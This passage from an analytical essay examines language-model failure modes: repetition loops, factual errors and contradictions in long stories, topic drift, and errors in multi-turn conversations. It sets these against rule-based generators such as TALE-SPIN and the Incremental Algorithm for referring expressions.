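Pipis and colleagues explain mathematically how imperfect learning can lead to a loop. Suppose that, at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. There are five possible next steps, each right for one of five equally common kinds of problem, and the student cannot tell these kinds apart.

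Training rewards the student for giving high probability to what the teacher wrote. If p is the chance of a restatement and n the number of steps that the student confuses, its average loss is

−p log q₀ − (1 − p) × (1/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

where q₀ is the probability it gives to the restatement and q₁ to qₙ are those it gives to the steps. Their Proposition 3.1 proves that the loss is lowest when q₀ = p and every other q is (1 − p)/n. The result is easy to check by counting. In 100 such moments, spread evenly over the five kinds of problem, the teacher restates a fact 30 times and takes each of the five steps 14 times. A student that ignores the kind of problem can do no better than match those frequencies:

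| Next move | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| the right step | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| each of the other four steps | 0 | 0.14 |
| restating an earlier fact | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Greedy decoding now picks the restatement, even though the student gives a total of 0.70 to moving on, because that total is split among three steps at about 0.23 each. If the student confused only two steps, each would have 0.35 and greedy decoding would pick one of them. The restatement doesn't advance the proof, so the program picks it again.

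Adding randomness by sampling at temperature 1 breaks the loop, since the program then moves on 70% of the time, but it takes the right step only 14% of the time. Pipis and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small network to find its way through a graph with five paths leading from a junction. In one version of the task, the network reached the goal 72.25% of the time when sampling at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 moves, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The researchers therefore call temperature a stopgap.

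Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and went back to the start after each failure. The network learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2, but its small errors tended to make the same paths slightly more likely on every return. Greedy decoding therefore kept trying those paths and reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases, compared with about 99% at every tested temperature above zero.

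Evidence from a real model fits the first mechanism. One AIME problem asks about letters grouped into pairs, and the student, the smaller OpenThinker3, got stuck restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its response just before the final loop and had both student and teacher continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful insight. The test covers only one problem, and they could not list every step that the student might have confused, which the proposition requires.

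### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable, even for most phrases they chose at random. A small share of looping examples in the training data is enough to produce this effect. When Pipis and colleagues made one in 1,000 of the training walks an endless loop, the network's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued.

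Nucleus sampling, the 2019 remedy, prevents many loops from starting but can make it impossible to escape one that has started. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that if the next token of a loop has a probability of at least 0.9, a program with a threshold of 0.9 keeps that token and discards every alternative. They fed eleven open models passages repeated up to 200 times. Depending on the test, 71% to 100% of the passages were locked in this way through the last ten repetitions, compared with none when the models sampled from the full vocabulary.

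Looping also depends on the kind of text requested. With default settings, Qwen3-4B never looped on Chen and Wang's prose prompts but looped on 21% of those asking for structured output, such as lists of records. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows each time the same continuation recurs, which cut the loops in 1,800 structured texts from 167 to 34 and left none running to the length limit. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) intervenes earlier and reports that changing the first two tokens of a loop can be enough to prevent it. Both methods change the output without giving the network new knowledge.

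### Training data and the network

Another explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training text does. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the text in each of five collections by how repetitive it was, divided each collection into six parts and trained a copy of GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. The link is more than a correlation, because output became less repetitive when the researchers prevented the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training.

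The same account helps explain why instruction training reduced repetition. In text generated by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 47.79% of two-token sequences were repeats. Further training on instructions and responses that contained little repetition reduced this to 15.08%. Training on instruction data made from Wikipedia articles, which contained more repetition, raised it to 54.10%, so the instructions themselves were evidently not the cause of the reduction.

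However, data cannot be the whole explanation. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same dataset, the Pile. The test started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, giving the model only the latest two as input. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starting pairs, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M. Both are transformers, the standard kind of network for language models, and come from the same laboratory.

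Vera Zúñiga notes that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data. The test is also far from ordinary use, since showing a model a few more tokens can change the result completely. It does show that networks trained on the same data can differ in their tendency to repeat, as one would expect if errors in learning matter. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which reviews the competing explanations, concludes that the training objective, the network's internal patterns and the decoding rule interact. This explanation is the most plausible, because researchers have reduced repetition by changing each of the three.

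### The strongest models of 2026

Most of these experiments used small open models, because researchers need access to a network's probabilities or training. Duan and colleagues also tested some commercial models from 2025, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 never looped on AIME problems but looped on about 5% to 7% of LoopBench. Almost all of those loops were strings of digits in long calculations, where a correct answer may contain repeating digits that set off the loop.

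*Answer Thrashing*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related fault in which the model repeatedly wrote an answer that conflicted with its own reasoning. In one case, it kept writing "81.0 mW" after working out that the answer was 405 or 810. The fault occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Claude Opus 4.6, and the model usually recovered.

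Repetition can also come from the software around a model. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Fixes Bug Causing Claude to Seem Forgetful, Repetitive* reports that a fault deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn of a session. Without a record of what it had done, Claude repeated itself, as a person might if shown only part of a conversation.

None of this gives a loop rate for the strongest models of late 2026. *CLASHarness* (2026) comes closest, because it counts the steps that agents take on a computer after their last necessary action. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 2.3 such steps out of 26.1, and Claude Opus 5 took 1.5 out of 11.1. Those steps may include sensible checks as well as repetition, so the figures are weak evidence about loops in text.

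### What loops say about understanding

GPT-2's loops are weak evidence for premise 3, the claim that language models lack understanding, because a different way of picking tokens removed nearly all of them. Loops on hard problems are better evidence. Pipis and colleagues describe a mechanism in which the model repeats itself because it cannot tell the right step from the wrong ones, which is a lack of understanding if understanding is an ability. Duan and colleagues found that the reasoning often starts repeating before the wording does. Their detector caught about three-quarters of loops of repeated statements, typically more than 40 sentences in advance, though it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. A defender of premise 3 can fairly say that these loops reflect a failure to make progress on the problem as well as repeated wording.

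But only particular models fail this way, and only on particular steps. The larger teacher, which also has no hand-written meaning representations, usually made progress from the same point in the problem about pairs of letters. Some loops also start after the model has solved the problem. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems than on hard ones because it often found the answer and then repeated indefinitely that it was about to present it.

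Rule-based generators repeat themselves for a simpler reason: their developers gave them few ways to say the same thing. That suits SumTime's wind forecasts, but a longer text can become dull if the program uses the same sentence pattern for one fact after another. A program that writes one sentence for each fact in a finite list does stop at the end of the list. An explicit content specification therefore does protect against endless loops, but the program needs only the list for this, not an ontology that defines what the facts mean.

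## False statements about the world and contradictions within a text

A text can get things wrong in at least three ways, and a writer needs different knowledge to avoid each. OpenAI gave only one example of GPT-2's "world modeling failures", fires burning under water.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| an impossibility | a campfire burns on the sea bed | general knowledge about fire and water |
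| a falsehood | Tom secured the painting at noon, when he really did it at 9:02 | a record of that particular event |
| a contradiction | Elena has green eyes in chapter 4 and brown eyes in chapter 8 | the earlier text |

In OntoAgent, the ontology could rule out the campfire, and the agent's episodic memory could correct the time. To keep Elena's eyes green, the agent would also have to store what it had already written about her. A language model has no separate stores like these.

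Of these three errors, the campfire is the best evidence for premise 3, the claim that language models lack understanding, because it suggests that the writer does not know what fire is. Someone who gets the time wrong by three hours may still understand what it means to hang a painting, and someone who changes Elena's eye colour has probably just forgotten an earlier page.

### When fire can burn under water

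Even the campfire example is less clear than it looks. Divers can cut steel with a torch that burns under water because a hose supplies it with oxygen. An ontology with a simple rule against underwater fires would reject a true sentence about those divers, so its builders would have to base the rule on oxygen instead of water.

In fiction, the author decides what is possible. If the characters in a cartoon live on the sea bed and cook over campfires, a fire that goes out because it is wet contradicts what the story has established. A program that checked every sentence against ordinary physics would miss this error and wrongly flag the fires that burn.

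Some contradictions also depend on general knowledge. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Lady Emily, who takes out an iPhone in Victorian London. This is a mistake even if the story never says that iPhones don't exist. To spot it, a reader has to know roughly when the iPhone was invented and be sure that the story is not about time travel.

### Questions that are easy for people

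The best recent evidence on everyday knowledge is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions on topics such as counting, simple logic, following instructions and the positions of objects. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. For each question, at least one existing model had to give a wrong answer at least once, and at least three out of four people had to solve the original.

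The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has 16 chances to fail. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors were random, it would have got all 16 tries in a group right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It actually scored 92.4%, because nearly all its errors came from a few questions that it got wrong every time.

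Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Missing knowledge does not easily explain the second half, because a model that usually answers a question correctly seems to have the ability but use it unreliably. Similarly, the taxi network had a fairly good map but still lost track of its position.

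Most of the errors also had little to do with language. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture or misjudging which way an arrow pointed, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. By the stricter measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on groups without pictures and 64% to 89% on groups with pictures. A false count of the mugs in a photo doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of a mug.

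These causes were assigned by a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, which was itself one of the models tested. Kelly and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand and had a second model label all the cases again. The two models agreed on the cause in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of visual errors, so the 73% figure is probably about right.

The test provides much less evidence about errors such as fires under water. Only 16 of the 544 questions, in four groups, concern physical common sense, such as gravity or whether an object still exists when it is out of sight. Giving the models more time to reason raised their average score on these groups by 13.8 percentage points, which suggests that they often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. This is a rough estimate, because a single group changes a model's score by 25 points.

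The errors that best support the critics involve altered riddles. If someone changes a crucial detail of a well-known riddle, a model may still give the textbook answer, as if it had recognised the words without considering what they now meant. This error and accepting a false premise together made up 8% of wrong answers and fewer than one in 100 of all answers, even though Kelly and colleagues had looked for questions that models get wrong.

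When Kelly and colleagues asked people about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty. On the original questions that stayed in the test, a person working alone was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. This does not show that the models are better at everyday reasoning, because earlier models' failures and people's successes both influenced which questions stayed in. But since people make this kind of mistake too, an occasional absurd answer does not show that whoever gave it understands nothing. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people the same question repeatedly, so their performance on the stricter measure is unknown.

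### Contradictions in long stories

A model has few chances to contradict itself in a short answer, so Li and colleagues wrote ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. One is about a dog that has to give up table scraps for a strict diet. OpenAI's o4-mini model then searched the resulting stories for passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted both halves of every contradiction it found.

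| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B-64k | 3.66 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5 wrote about seven times as much. The two weakest models in the table wrote only about 1,500 words when the prompt asked for at least 8,000, so their scores reflect their short length as well as their errors. One error in a story that short counts as nearly seven per 10,000 words. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 are several versions ahead of them.

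Most of the errors concerned time or facts such as names, numbers and appearances. In one story, a label dates a grandmother's gift of books to 1983, but her granddaughter remembers it from middle school, which she attended in the late 1970s. To avoid this contradiction, a model has to retain the date on the label and work out how old the granddaughter was then.

The distance between two contradictory statements varied with the kind of error. It averaged 31% of the story for contradictions about places (about 2,800 words in a story as long as GPT-5's), 30% for dates, and only 5% for shifts in narration from "I" to "she". Many contradictions about places and dates therefore seem to be failures to use something from much earlier in the text, and keeping a separate record of the story's facts might prevent some of them.

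Li and colleagues found that the number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to a story's length, which suggests that the risk per page stayed fairly steady. This is better than if every pair of sentences carried the same risk. Each new sentence in a long story has more earlier sentences to conflict with, so a story twice as long would then have about four times as many contradictions.

Li and colleagues also measured the entropy of two Qwen3 models, meaning how widely the models spread probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy was higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole, by 12% for the larger model and 19% for the smaller one. They conclude that models do not make these errors unknowingly, and they suggest running a check whenever entropy is high. The check seems sensible, but the conclusion goes too far. Names, dates and numbers are usually harder to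 predict than other words, and contradictions about facts tend to involve them. The higher entropy may therefore reflect the passages' content rather than any awareness of a mistake.

### How far to trust the judge

All these figures depend on o4-mini's ability to recognise a contradiction. To test it, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. o4-mini found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were deliberate ones. Two professional web novelists read the same stories and on average found fewer than a fifth of the errors. However, the novelists earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so the comparison shows little about what a careful editor would find.

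The judge missed 45% of the planted errors, so the true error rates could be a good deal higher than those in the table. False alarms inflate the reported rates, and they matter more when real errors are rare. The test stories had five planted errors each, whereas the judge reported only about one error per 11 stories by GPT-5.

In the test, the judge reported 72 errors that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories, it reported 0.37 errors per story in total. Some of the 72 may have been real mistakes that the other model made by accident. But if most were false alarms, and the judge raised them as often in Claude's stories, they could account for much of Claude's score.

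The judge also has trouble distinguishing a mistake from a surprise. In one of Li and colleagues' published examples, Sarah, a very shy student, suddenly stands up and tells the class how amazing she is. Her classmates are "completely surprised by this unexpected behavior", so the change looks deliberate. In another example, John goes to the cinema "yesterday" and tells his colleagues "this morning" about last night's film. These details do not seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recognise contradictions that serve a purpose, such as those that set up a surprise ending.

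The ranking is more reliable than the individual scores because the same judge scored every model's stories. The difference between GPT-5 and the weakest models is far too large to be explained by a few false alarms, but the smaller differences are less certain. The judge, o4-mini, may also miss the kinds of mistakes GPT-5 tends to make, since both models come from OpenAI.

### A story generator with written rules

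Explicit knowledge did not prevent errors like these in TALE-SPIN, a story generator that James Meehan developed at Yale University in 1975 and 1976. *The Metanovel* (Meehan, 1976) lists the kinds of knowledge the program used, which included the physical world, social relationships, hunger and thirst, and how to make plans. *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (Dehn, 1981) gives an example of the program's rules about physical causes: if Irving Bird ate a worm, the worm ceased to exist.

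TALE-SPIN worked in the order that McShane and Leon recommend. It gave its characters goals and beliefs, worked out what they would do, and only then described the events in English. Many of its stories were sensible but dull accounts of bears looking for honey. Meehan called the others mis-spun tales, and he collected them and pinned them up in the corridors.

The most famous is about Henry Ant, who is thirsty and walks to the river bank, where his good friend Bill Bird is sitting. It ends: "Henry slipped and fell in the river. Gravity drowned." Montfort and Kusnick, in *Off the Beaten Plot*, attribute this to the fact that Meehan had implemented gravity as a character. The reasoning probably went like this:

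1. Henry slips, so the program records that gravity moves Henry into the river.
2. A character who moves something usually ends up in the same place. A bear that carries honey home, for example, is then at home too. The program therefore concludes that gravity is in the river.
3. A character in a river drowns unless it can get out or get help.
4. Gravity cannot swim or fly and has no friends, so it drowns.

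The rules are reasonable for bears and birds, but the program mistakenly applies them to gravity. The fix is to represent a fall as a force acting on Henry, with its own rules for the consequences. The program can then conclude that Henry is in the river without also putting gravity there.

An ontology like OntoAgent's might have caught this error if it allowed only living things to drown. But that depends on how people classify things. TALE-SPIN treated gravity as a character, so a rule that only characters can drown would not have caught the error. And if a program only suppressed the sentence, its record of the story would still place gravity in the river, which could cause more errors later.

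Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012) reprints another version, in which Henry is "unable to call for help" and drowns. The story is possible, but it is odd that his good friend Bill Bird sits on the bank and does nothing. People would assume that Bill could see what was happening, but someone had to write a rule for that in the program as well.

### A lie told out of kindness

Other errors cannot be fixed by changing one rule. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.5*, traces one such error through a story in which Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey. George has nothing to gain by answering, so TALE-SPIN prompts the user to say how kind George is. The user replies "somewhat", and the program determines that George will answer out of kindness.

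It then runs a separate procedure for passing on information. The first procedure does not supply George's reason for answering, so the second prompts the user to say whether George feels deceptive towards Arthur. The user says "a lot", and George lies about the honey. The story therefore has George decide to help Arthur and then deceive him, with kindness as the reason for both.

Every statement in this story is possible, so no rule about what can happen would reject it, but George's motive disappears between two steps of the program. Wardrip-Fruin finds the same fault in a love story, where a woman goes to bed with a man and then walks home to sleep. This happens because the procedure for resting does not check what came before. Changing any single procedure would leave the problem in the others, because the procedures worked largely independently.

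TALE-SPIN could also get stuck in a loop. The blog Grand Text Auto (2008) describes a tale in which Joe Bear needs to find a worm and decides to ask Irving Bird. Irving will answer only if Joe brings him a worm, so Joe forms the same goal over and over. This could happen because TALE-SPIN used rules to work out its own content instead of working through a finite list of facts.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

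When TALE-SPIN made an error, Meehan could look for the rule responsible and change it. Sometimes the change was probably easy. A reader's comment in *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2006) describes a later version of the program in which the police want to know where a family has hidden some drugs. Their plan for beating information out of someone did not require them to believe that the person had the information. Nobody in the family knew the answer, so the police beat up all of them. Adding the missing condition would fix the plan in every later story.

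It is harder to know what else a change will do. Meehan recalled in 2006 that the most interesting part of the work was adding new rules "without being able to predict exactly how that rule would interact" with the rest. The result could be a happy surprise or another mis-spun tale. Being able to read every rule did not tell him which it would be, so he had to run the program and read the stories. (Nobody can repeat his tests now, because the original code seems to be lost.)

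A language model contains no readable rule that a developer could correct. A developer can find a question the model gets wrong, but the cause may be specific to that question. Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on exactly one of the four variants and got the other three right on all six tries. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. On that variant, 78 of the 18 models' 108 answers failed, compared with 11 failed answers on the other three variants combined. Something about it must have been difficult for models from several companies, but the scores do not show what.

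By contrast, TALE-SPIN's faulty rule about falling would have affected any character who fell into the river. This makes a fault in a rule-based program easier to notice and test for, but it also means that a single mistake by a developer can spoil every story that depends on the rule.

An advantage of language models is that developers can reduce many errors at once without diagnosing any of them. When Kelly and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reason as long as possible instead of briefly, its score on the stricter measure rose from 35% to 68%, but it used about 200 times as many reasoning tokens. The gains also depended heavily on the task. More reasoning raised the average score of the 18 models by only 1.9 points for counting objects in pictures.

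Researchers can sometimes correct the network itself, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network, but this is much harder than looking up a rule.

Correcting the text is often the practical way to fix a long story. A judge like o4-mini can quote the two contradictory statements, and a person or a second model can then decide which one to change. This works even if nobody knows why the error occurred. However, restoring Elena's green eyes in one story doesn't make the model less likely to make the same mistake in the next, whereas correcting the rule about falling would prevent gravity from ending up in the river in every later story.

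## Staying on topic and fitting the situation

A text can be true and consistent but still useless to its reader. McShane and Leon say that language models change topic erratically, which damages topical coherence, or how well each part of a text serves the whole. They also say that the models have difficulty with contextual relevance, which means suiting a particular listener, purpose and moment.

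A text can be coherent without being relevant, and vice versa. Suppose a ship's mechanic beside an overheating engine asks where the spare thermostat is. A well-organised history of the thermostat would be coherent but irrelevant. In the reply "Second drawer. The captain wants you on deck. Don't touch that pipe", every sentence would be relevant, although the three have no common topic.

### How a text wanders

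A language model chooses each token from its context, the stretch of text it can process at once. GPT-2's context held only 1,024 tokens. In a longer text, the opening dropped out of the context, leaving the network with no record of what the text was supposed to be about.

*RangeSWA* (2026) shows a similar effect in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of adding one token at a time. Passages tended to drift off topic when each part could draw only on a short window of nearby text, and they repeated themselves a great deal when every part could draw on the whole passage. The paper's own method kept to one topic in a sample of about 1,500 words and repeated little, but overall coherence still needs work, according to the paper.

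When a model changes topic within two sentences, word association is a more likely cause than a short context, which can't explain so quick a change. In a test from *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025), a standard model continued "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the" with "ground" and then an encyclopedia-style sentence about Batman. A version with its vocabulary restricted to keep it on topic wrote about small brown bats instead. The prompts were designed to trigger such jumps, so the test does not show how often they happen. The restricted version also wrote that a bank collapsed because the flow of money was "not enough to keep it from collapsing", which is on topic but circular.

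A rule-based document planner prevents this kind of drift by choosing and ordering the points before the program chooses any words. The Heathrow forecast cannot turn into a history of the airport because its plan contains only weather. In open conversation, though, the planner would itself have to determine what is relevant.

Drift is also hard to measure. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) compares the content words in the first and last thirds of a text and calculates

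drift = 1 − (words in both thirds) / (words in either third)

Greedy decoding got by far the lowest, and therefore best, score, 0.454, because its output kept repeating the same words. The other methods all scored above 0.88. But new words also appear as a good essay develops, so a text can score high without straying off topic.

### Longer contexts and tidier essays

Contexts have grown much longer since GPT-2. The research group Epoch AI uses a request with 900,000 tokens of context to illustrate the cost of running Claude Opus 5. It also notes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by default condenses its context before it reaches 272,000 tokens. But a model may use a long context badly. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells software for retrieving short, relevant passages, so it has an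 interest in this result, but the multi-turn studies below also show models failing to use information in their context.

Very long outputs remained difficult in 2025. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that models could write more than 10,000 words at a time, but that earlier studies had often found that such texts drifted off topic and their structure broke down.

Essays by current models seem to have the opposite fault to "erratic topic switching", as they are more regular than human essays. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared the structure of essays by people and by models in two sets, one of which used material from *The New York Times*. In that set, people followed a supporting paragraph with more support 50.5% of the time and with a proposal 12.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% and 29.4% for models. Prompts that asked for more varied essays made little difference.

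Text can have a regular structure without being coherent. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison of stories that people and current models wrote for the same sequences of film images. People had the highest combined score on five measures, which included changes of topic and how long characters stayed in the story. The models came close to people on some measures but not on others. The combined score also rises with the range of implied links between sentences, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a story strayed from its subject.

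Instruction training and written-out planning probably both help models stay on topic. A request for an essay states the topic, and a reasoning model can first write an outline in ordinary language, which does the job of a document planner. None of these comparisons measures how much each contributes.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

People often leave out part of what they want and add it later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models cope with this. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time.

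In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. He loses eight an hour to melting, so he gains 12 and needs five hours. In the version split across several messages, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed and the target of 60, and the last one mentions the melting. A model that answers before the last message will calculate three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

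Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten attempts at each instruction. They gave each instruction whole, in pieces over several messages, and as a list of all the pieces in a single message. The list checks whether the rewording alone makes the tasks harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, had these average scores out of 100:

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
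|---|---|---|---|
| writing Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| giving commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| writing a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| school mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Splitting the instruction over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39% across all models and tasks. Giving the list in a single message lowered them by only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest.

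The models could often still do the tasks, but they had become unreliable. Scores for the best attempts fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a gap of about 30 points remained even when the temperature was set to zero for both the model and the simulated user.

Laban and colleagues identify several causes. The models tried to answer in full too early, guessed at missing details, and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Translation was an exception. When the user gave them a German document two sentences at a time, the two models tested did about as well as when they received it all at once, since a new sentence rarely changes how to translate the earlier ones.

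The simulated user was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and it was more orderly than real users. It added one piece per message and never changed what it asked for. The scoring was also generous. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation, even if a later message led to a worse one. Both choices probably make the measured loss smaller than the loss in real use.

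Later models have improved. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version that scored only the final answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

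*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question in a conversation to 59.0 on the third, then stayed at about 60. This fits the simulations, but follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, and the comparison does not control for this.

### Missing information or unused information

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defend the models' early guesses. Training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones, so it makes sense for a model to guess what a typical user would want. In their view, the problem is that users leave out information that neither a larger model nor more reasoning can recover.

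They tested this on four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from an average of about 91 to 48.5. They then tried several ways of helping GPT-4o-mini:

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Average score |
|---|---|
| the whole instruction | 86.9 |
| the pieces over several messages | 53.6 |
| the pieces, with a summary | 54.7 |
| the pieces, with a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user | 56.5 |
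| one complete request that another program wrote from the conversation | 73.9 |

The last result undermines their explanation. The program that wrote the complete request was a language model reading the same conversation, with some general rules drawn from a few earlier examples. It had no access to facts that the user had not mentioned. The user had supplied every piece of information by the end of each conversation, but the model answering the user had failed to combine them.

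To test how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer, Li and colleagues replaced them all with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write that answer again. Scores for commands to other software rose by 22.3 points, but scores for code fell by 13.3. A plausible reason is that an early wrong command misleads the model, while an unfinished program gives it something to build on. Across the tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so deleting every earlier reply is a crude remedy.

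In a test by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when the simulated user repeated everything at the end of the conversation, but it scored 93.0 when it had the whole instruction from the start. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model for a summary of everything they have said so far and paste it into a new conversation.

These results unexpectedly give some support to premise 4, that the models make errors because they lack explicit meaning representations. Writing an explicit statement of what the user wants before the answer prevents many of the errors. But the statement is in ordinary English, and a language model can write it, so the results do not show that the system needs an ontology.

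### More context than the conversation

McShane and Leon complained that a model's main source of context is "typically just a dialog history". This was a fair criticism of many dialogue systems in 2021, but current ones also receive retrieved documents, stored memories, images and output from other software. Even in Laban and colleagues' tests, the models received the layout of the database or a list of available commands.

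A model may have this information and still not use it well. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, stored facts about the user raised the score by only 2.9 points. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested questions that require several facts and found that retrieved documents improved the answers. But with every retrieval method, the answers were worse on average when the question was given in pieces, and the method that did best on complete questions lost the most points. The critics' complaint is therefore still partly right about how models use context, although it is out of date about where the context comes from.

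### Asking or assuming

People in conversation rely on common ground, the information they share and know they share. When they are unsure what they share, they can ask. Language models sometimes ask too. Laban and colleagues noticed in early trials that the models often asked about specific missing details, so they designed the simulated user to reply with the relevant information.

Even so, the models tended to answer too soon. Liu and colleagues describe a related misunderstanding, in which the model treats a new detail from the user as approval of its last answer, even though the user hasn't commented on that answer. For example, if a model guesses how many snowballs Jay needs and the user then mentions only his speed, the model may continue as if the user had accepted its guess.

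It is not always better for a model to ask the user more questions. Liu and colleagues point out that users usually expect an immediate answer, even a provisional one, and someone who wants a poem about a dog may not want to specify the breed first. A guess does little harm if the model states it clearly and drops it when the user says something different, but the tests suggest that models are particularly bad at dropping their guesses.

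An explicit representation can make missing information easier to notice. For example, the OntoAgent robot asked Daniel about the thermostat because its record of the part had gaps. A language model has no built-in list of features to fill in. A developer could give it one in plain text, but in either system the list covers only the gaps that somebody anticipated.

### The black dog or the small dog

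Choosing a phrase to pick out an object is a small, exact test of contextual relevance, because the right phrase depends on what else is there. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, describe a method called the Incremental Algorithm. In their example, the program has to identify the first of these three animals:

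| Animal | Type | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | dog | black | small |
| first rival | dog | white | large |
| second rival | cat | black | small |

The program goes through a fixed list of properties, here type, then colour, then size. It keeps a property only if it rules out a rival that is still in the running:

1. "Dog" rules out the cat, so the program keeps it.
2. "Black" rules out the white dog, so the program keeps that too.
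3. No rivals remain, so the program stops without considering size.

The result is "the black dog". If size came before colour in the list, the program would produce "the small dog", which identifies the animal equally well.

The program leaves out unnecessary words because listeners may draw unintended conclusions from them. In a room with only one table, "Sit by the brown wooden table" suggests that the colour and material matter. *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* reduces the rule to "Don't include elements that don't do anything".

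Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm never goes back to remove a word it has chosen, so it sometimes keeps one that later turns out to be unnecessary. A search for the shortest possible description would avoid this, but the number of combinations to check grows too quickly. Finding a description with five properties out of 50 could mean checking more than two million.

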